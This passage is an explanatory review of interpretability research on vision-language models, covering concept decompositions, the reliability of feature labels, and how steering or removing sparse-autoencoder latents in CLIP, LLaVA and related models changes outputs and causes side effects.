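Another approach is to avoid naming features afterwards. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, start with a fixed vocabulary and describe every image as a mixture of its words. They argue that labels added later can be too simple or too broad. Their method, GRACE, compares an image's embedding with each word's text vector $t_j$ and turns the similarities into weights $w_j$ that sum to 1, with a small network reducing the weights of irrelevant words. It then reconstructs the image embedding as

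$$\tilde{x}=\sum_j w_j\,Q\,t_j.$$

The learned matrix $Q$ rotates or reflects all the text vectors together to make them more compatible with image embeddings. Exact reconstruction from text vectors is hard, so GRACE is trained to preserve the similarities between images instead.

Using the reconstructions lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's accuracy from 61.9% to 48.0% on ImageNet, from 80.9% to 62.7% on Food101, and from 63.4% to 32.1% on Flowers102. SpLiCE, an earlier method that fits each image separately, reached 42.9% on ImageNet.

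Peirone and colleagues also compared GRACE with people's judgments of how similar two videos are, using a different vision-language model. The similarity of GRACE's weights correlated at 0.56 with these judgments, compared with 0.51 for SpLiCE's weights and 0.52 for the original model's usual score. This supports the weights as a measure of similarity. It doesn't test the labels, because swapping the words "dog" and "teapot" throughout the vocabulary list, without changing any weights, would leave every similarity the same.

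The weights can reveal associations in the model or its data. The strongest word for photos of rickshaws was "tokyo", and "chile" and "indonesia" were among the top words for volcanoes. But "casio g", apparently from the name of a watch, was also among the top words for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. It may be the closest available word for an electronic display. Every label from a fixed vocabulary is readable, but it may name something that isn't in the picture.

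### Which uses tolerate an imperfect label?

A label can be quite inaccurate and still be useful for search. Someone who wants 20 photos of dogs can use a dog latent that misses poodles and still get 20 correct results. Users can also easily spot and discard false matches. In one of Zaigrajew and colleagues' examples, the query was a photo of an Irish police vehicle. Raising the "germany" latent changed the second-closest result from a British police vehicle to a German one, so a user could see at once that the label worked.

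Measuring associations requires more care, because missed cases can distort the result even if every detection is correct. Suppose men and women in a dataset wear glasses equally often, but women more often wear thin frames, which the "glasses" latent misses. Glasses would then seem to be associated with men.

Errors in a feature's label matter most when an auditor uses the feature to check that a concept is absent. A latent labelled "dog" might miss poodles, so its inactivity doesn't show that a collection contains no dogs. The auditor should also check narrower latents and a classifier trained on labelled photos, and measure how often all these detectors together miss known examples. If the detectors together find the dogs in all of 300 randomly chosen dog photos, the auditor can be 95% confident that they would find the dogs in at least 99% of similar photos. But if the 300 photos include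 no poodles, the test doesn't measure how often the detectors miss poodles.

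## What else changes when a feature is edited?

Editing a latent needs more care than searching with it, because an edit changes everything the latent contributes to the model, including effects its label doesn't describe.

### The arithmetic of an edit

Researchers steer a model by changing its activation $h$ at one layer and letting the later layers run as usual. The simplest edit adds strength $a$ along a direction $d$ of length one. The reading for another concept, along its own direction $v$, then shifts by

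$$v\cdot(h+a\,d)-v\cdot h=a\,(v\cdot d).$$

At strength 2 and a cosine of 0.3, the shift is 0.6. If a photo of a wolf normally gives a wolf reading of 1, boosting "dog" by 2 would raise the wolf reading of every photo by more than half that amount. The shift is the same whether or not dogs and wolves ever appear together, so editing one latent can change the reading of another even when the two have no effective interference.

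Changing a latent's activation from $z$ to $\alpha$ likewise adds $\alpha-z$ along its decoder direction. Removing the latent means setting $\alpha$ to 0, which changes nothing on inputs where the latent is already inactive.

Some researchers add this change to the original activation, while others replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, which also discards whatever the dictionary misses. This loss can lower accuracy even when no feature is edited. In tests by Qin and colleagues, reconstructions from the Prisma autoencoder lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a smaller drop of 0.12% from unedited reconstructions in a vision transformer.

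Edits to CLIP's final embedding also weaken unrelated concepts, just as adding an object to a photo does, because the embedding is always scaled to length one. For example, if an embedding is perpendicular to the dog direction, adding 2 along that direction reduces the embedding's similarity to any other vector perpendicular to that direction to 45% of its former value.

### Shared features, split concepts and oversized edits

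If one latent responds to both cellphones and rulers, removing it removes both. Related concepts often share latents. *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* reports an overlap of about 0.38 between the latents for bowls and plates, but almost none between unrelated classes. It therefore makes sense to check plates first when removing the latents for bowls.

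A concept can also remain after its latent is removed. In the earlier example of absorption, the dog latent is inactive on poodles, so removing it doesn't change the representation of any poodle photo. Removing the poodle latent also removes the dog signal it carries, so the dog reading on a poodle photo falls from 1 to 0.

Finally, a strong edit can push the activation outside the range that the later layers normally receive. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) gives an example from a language model, in which the researchers raised three latents together to make the model use a certain group of words:

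| Steering coefficient | Length of activation, relative to normal | Unrelated prompts that produced the words | Degenerate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.8% | 0% |
| 500 | 1.56 | 88.9% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 2.8% | 100% |

Doubling the coefficient turned a successful edit into one that broke every output. The useful range of coefficients can therefore be narrow, and a test at a single value may miss it.

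### How many latents can steer CLIP?

Joseph and colleagues measured how strongly individual latents can change CLIP's output. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 latents on the layers of ViT-B-32. To test a latent, they fixed its activation at one value on every patch of an image, compared the resulting image embedding with the text vectors of 5,000 words, and converted the similarities into probabilities.

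If $P_i(v)$ is the probability of word $v$ for image $i$ before the edit and $\tilde{P}_i(v)$ the probability after it, the steerability of latent $f$ across a set of images $I$ is

$$S_f=\sum_v\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\big(\tilde{P}_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2.$$

Joseph and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the sum over words, but their worked example includes it. If an edit spreads all the probability evenly over $n$ words that had almost none before, the score is about $1/n$. They call a latent steerable if its score is above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten such words.

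In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11%) passed this threshold. About 100 of them moved nearly all the probability to a single word, such as "dragon". The edits were extreme, since the researchers set each activation to 150, beyond which the output stopped changing. The researchers suggest that some of the other latents may work only in combination with others, in which case raising one alone would push the activation too far from normal.

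The score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so a latent that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score as well as one that promotes two words for the same animal. Side effects also raise the score. One latent with a perfect score makes CLIP answer "dragon" whatever the picture shows.

Neurons were about as likely to be steerable as latents, but there are far fewer neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the last layer's units, the roughly 12,300 latents could together steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the 192 neurons towards about 50. The sample therefore had 64 times as many latents as neurons, and the latents reached 11 times as many words. The dictionary offers a larger choice of edits, but this result doesn't show that a typical latent works better for steering than a typical neuron.

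### Removing hair color, backgrounds and written words

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether removing latents can stop CLIP from relying on misleading cues. For CelebA, the task was to classify a photographed person's gender, and the misleading cue was blond hair. They zeroed the latents whose average activation was higher on photos of blond people by at least some threshold. For Waterbirds, they did the same with latents for land or water backgrounds.

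They chose the thresholds on a validation set in two ways. The strict rule had to preserve overall accuracy, while the relaxed rule allowed accuracy in other groups to fall by up to 4%. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that each kind of edit achieved on the worst-performing group in any layer:

| Test | No edit | Chosen neurons | Random latents | Chosen latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
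| CelebA, strict | 77.8 | 78.9 | 77.8 | 81.1 |
| CelebA, relaxed | 77.8 | 80.6 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, strict | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| Waterbirds, relaxed | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 36.6 |

Overall accuracy didn't fall in any of the four best cases. In the relaxed condition, it rose from 92.8% to 94.7% on CelebA and from 68.8% to 70.1% on Waterbirds.

The strict gains are small. The CelebA percentages are all consistent with a worst group of 180 photos, so the improvement from 77.8% to 81.1% would be six photos. It is also the best result from dozens of combinations of layer and dictionary. The researchers tested random latents in just as many combinations and found no gain, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. They tested neurons fewer times, because that test could be run only once per layer.

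On Waterbirds, CLIP still misclassified most birds in the worst group even after the relaxed edit. Gandelsman and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on the same dataset by 25 points by replacing the outputs of a few attention heads with their averages, though they used a larger model that started at 47.7%. These results therefore don't clearly show that dictionary latents are the best place to intervene.

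The third test concerned written words that mislead CLIP, such as "tiger" on a photo of something else. Joseph and colleagues added such words to photos and found latents that were more active with the words than without them. They also selected every latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one of these, which helps if the dictionary has split the concept of written text across several latents. They removed both groups, 495 latents or about 1% of the dictionary.

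They compared this edit with Defense-Prefix, a method that places a learned token before each class name and leaves the image encoder alone. These are the accuracies on three sets of attacked images:

| Defense | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' set |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| removing latents | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

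Removing latents alone did slightly worse than Defense-Prefix on two of the three sets, but the combination matched or beat both.

The edit also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos by 0.7 percentage points. That is a net loss of 350 correct classifications across the 50,000 validation photos, equal to the number of photos in seven of the 1,000 classes. If most of the losses fell on classes that CLIP recognises partly by reading, such as menus and street signs, the edit would be harmful for some uses. Joseph and colleagues don't give results by class, and they didn't test whether the edited model can still read text when reading is the task.

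### Steering a chatbot through its image encoder

Editing a CLIP feature can also change what LLaVA writes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues inserted a Matryoshka autoencoder between CLIP and LLaVA's language model. They set one latent to a fixed value on all image tokens and passed the edited reconstruction to the language model, which they left unchanged.

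In one example, LLaVA was given a plain white image and asked for a short love poem. As a latent for pencils was raised, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. In another example, a latent for knives was lowered below zero while LLaVA described knives and strawberries on a cutting board. LLaVA first mistook the knives for wooden utensils and then left them out, but it continued to mention the board and the strawberries.

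For a broader test, they asked LLaVA to name what the image showed in one word, with and without a latent fixed at 100. They then used CLIP to measure how similar the word was to the 16 images that most activated the latent:

| Input | Similarity without steering | Similarity with steering |
|---|---|---|
| white image, 1,000 latents | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet photos, 10 latents | 0.211 | 0.263 |

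Random pairs of an image and a class name average 0.185 on this measure, and correct pairs average 0.283. Steering therefore closed about half of the distance between those two values. (The "22%" in the paper is the increase in the raw score, which understates the effect on this scale.)

A one-word answer can show that the target concept appeared, but not what happened to the rest of the picture. The only evidence that other objects remain comes from examples like the strawberries. The similarity score also comes from a CLIP model, which may conflate the same concepts as the steered model.

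Some side effects are visible in generated images. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered UnCLIP, which turns CLIP embeddings into pictures. Raising latents from an ordinary sparse autoencoder tended to produce noisier pictures than raising latents from the paper's own variant. This comparison also rests on selected examples.

### Steering Sparse CLIP

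Sparse CLIP needs no reconstruction, because its features are the coordinates of its own embedding. Changing one coordinate doesn't change the others, but two concepts can still use the same coordinate. For example, if someone raises a coordinate by 2 to add a cat, and the text vector for "tiger" has a value of 0.3 on that coordinate, the dot product with "tiger" rises by 0.6.

Qin and colleagues connected the Sparse+ model to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model, and trained the combination to answer questions about images. They then steered it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, asking for the main subject each time. For every photo, they made two changes:

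1. They passed the name of the correct class through the text encoder, found its $K$ most active features, and set those features to zero in the image.
2. They picked another class at random, found its top $K$ features in the same way, and set them to a chosen steering strength.

This procedure depends on features that respond to both images and text. If the dictionary is split by modality, the top features for the word "dog" might be inactive on every photo of a dog, so setting them to zero would not affect those photos' representations.

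Qin and colleagues suppressed a concept's top features and boosted a new concept at the same time. The answers moved away from the correct class and towards the new one, as measured by a separate model that compares the meanings of texts. They conclude that suppressing the top features effectively removes the concept. But the answers moved further from the correct class when the boost was stronger, so some of the movement must come from the boost. Running the suppression alone would show how much.

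Boosting also broke the model in some cases. Qin and colleagues had asked for short answers, so they counted abnormally long ones as a sign of corruption. At high strengths, the share of long answers rose sharply with the number of boosted features, and answers stopped shifting towards the intended new class. They recommend a strength of 2.0 with only one or two features. This measure doesn't catch answers that are short, fluent and wrong, so the true rate of damage could be higher.

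### Does an edit work through another dictionary?

Dictionaries trained with different random seeds differ, so an edit that works with one might fail with another, even if both have a latent labelled "dog".

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on SigLIP and DINOv2. For each of three combinations of model, layer and width, Li trained five autoencoders with different seeds. A one-to-one matching paired latents from different dictionaries by their decoder directions. Li then removed a latent and, separately, its match, and compared the resulting changes in the encoder's output. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first latent and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error across a set of images is

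$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}.$$

The error is 0 if both edits have the same effect and 1 if the second edit has no effect. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second edit that changes the output in the same direction as the first, but only half as much, would just pass.

The table gives the results for 2,560 pairs in each setting. A close match is one in which the two latents' decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7, and so do their encoder directions:

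| Setting | Latents | Active per token | All pairs that pass | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 89% |

Only closely matched pairs passed. In the controls, no pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or gave the second autoencoder random decoder directions. The passing pairs therefore reflect something that both dictionaries learned from the model. The three settings differ in several ways, so they don't show whether the later layer, the narrower dictionary or the smaller number of active latents makes edits more repeatable.

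Few of the failures occur because the second dictionary simply splits a latent's contribution among several latents. If it did, a combination of those latents should reproduce the original edit. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second dictionary to each latent in the first, but for SigLIP this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,057 to 1,104.

Similar directions aren't enough, because two latents can point the same way but activate on different parts of an image. At the edited layer, the relative error between the two latents' contributions is

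$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the second latent's overall activation divided by the first's. If $c = 0.95$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, the error is 0.29, so the pair would fail at this layer even though its directions are nearly identical.

This layer error predicted the result of the full test well. With a cutoff of 0.25, it was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone. It is also much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per pair instead of 1.08 for DINOv2's layer 6. But it can't detect differences that grow in later layers. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 and an output error of 0.45, and remained on the wrong side of the cutoff when Li tested it on new images.

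For SigLIP, only a third of the sampled latents passed the output test with their matches in all four other dictionaries, so it is safer to reuse a published edit with its original dictionary or to repeat the test. Passing also doesn't show that an edit is selective. Two edits that each remove a "dog" latent can agree perfectly even if both also impair how the model handles wolves.

### Do simpler edits work as well?

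Researchers can find a direction for a concept without an autoencoder if they have labelled images. The difference of means is the average activation on images with the concept minus the average on images without it. A linear probe instead finds the direction that best separates the two groups. In both cases, one can remove the concept by projection:

$$\bar{h}=h-(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Removing a concept by projecting out a difference of means can also change correlated concepts. Suppose dogs and grass have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and grass appears in 80% of dog photos but only 30% of the others. The difference between the two groups' means is (1, 0.5), which includes some grass. Projecting it out of a photo with grass but no dog turns (0, 1) into (−0.4, 0.8), which reduces the grass component and adds a negative dog component.

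A probe can ignore the grass, but overlapping concepts are still a problem. If dogs lie along (1, 0) and wolves along (0.5, 0.87), a probe that separates them perfectly reads along (0.87, −0.5), at right angles to the wolf direction. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves wolf photos unchanged but turns a dog photo into (0.25, 0.43), the wolf vector at half strength.

An autoencoder latent can avoid both problems because its encoder and decoder directions can differ. A dog latent can be inactive on wolves even though the two concepts overlap, so removing it erases the dog signal without changing wolf embeddings. Autoencoders aren't required for this, since one could also measure the dog signal with a probe and subtract it along a separately estimated dog direction. The advantage is lost if the latent also responds to other concepts or fails to activate on some dogs, such as poodles.

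The most direct comparison for image models comes from Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, who tested edits to the final embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. They compared differences of means, linear probes and several ways of deriving a direction from autoencoder latents, usually with 500 images that had the concept and 500 that didn't. They measured two kinds of side effect:

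- Cross-concept robustness is how well one can still detect a concept after removing a different one.
- Collateral damage is the change in a classifier's performance on images that never contained the removed concept.

A linear support vector machine, a type of probe, separated concepts best and gave the directions that overlapped least. But it still caused collateral damage, often more than the autoencoder methods did. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that detection accuracy predicted side effects poorly, so the best detector of a concept isn't necessarily the best tool for removing it.

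The study's design probably understates what latents can do. To compare all methods equally, the study turned each one into a single direction and projected that direction out of every image. This removes a latent's ability to stay inactive on images without the concept, where collateral damage occurs.

Other evidence is mixed. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoder directions beat the difference of means at inserting and removing concepts. Its own method, which steers the image tokens that a language model receives, had a mean score of 1.43 out of 2 for removing concepts, against 1.06 for the best autoencoder trained on vision alone. The same procedure failed without an autoencoder during training. *SwordBench*, however, cites two earlier studies in which autoencoders often gave no cleaner directions than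 simple probes.

When choosing how to edit a feature, having labelled images may matter more than which method does best on average. Someone with 1,000 labelled photos can try a probe, a difference of means and a set of dictionary latents, and keep whichever has the smallest side effects. Without labels, only the dictionary offers directions to try, though checking their side effects still requires labelled images.

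### Which studies measured side effects?

Most steering experiments measure whether the target concept appeared or disappeared. Fewer measure what happened to everything else:

| Study | Edit | Measurement beyond the target concept |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues, steerability | raising single latents | how many words the effect spreads over, but not which concepts are lost |
| Joseph and colleagues, CelebA and Waterbirds | removing latents | accuracy on the main task, overall and in the worst group |
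| Joseph and colleagues, written words | removing 495 latents | average ImageNet accuracy |
| Pach and colleagues | fixing single latents | examples only |
| Qin and colleagues | suppressing and boosting features | abnormally long answers |
| Li | removing matched latents | total change in the output, without separating concepts |
| *SwordBench* | projecting out one direction | detection of other concepts, and accuracy on images without the removed concept |

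Of these, only *SwordBench* systematically tests whether removing one concept damages the readings of other concepts. Fereidouni and colleagues similarly compared each edit's effect on its target with its effect on other concepts, but in language models. Lee and colleagues' retrieval test with matched latents checked only whether the target object appeared.

For chatbots such as LLaVA, a similar test could use COCO photos, which are each labeled with several objects. One could suppress the knife latent while the model describes photos that show a knife and a bowl, then count how often the description still mentions the bowl. Running the same edit on photos with a bowl but no knife would separate damage to the bowl concept from general damage to the model's answers.
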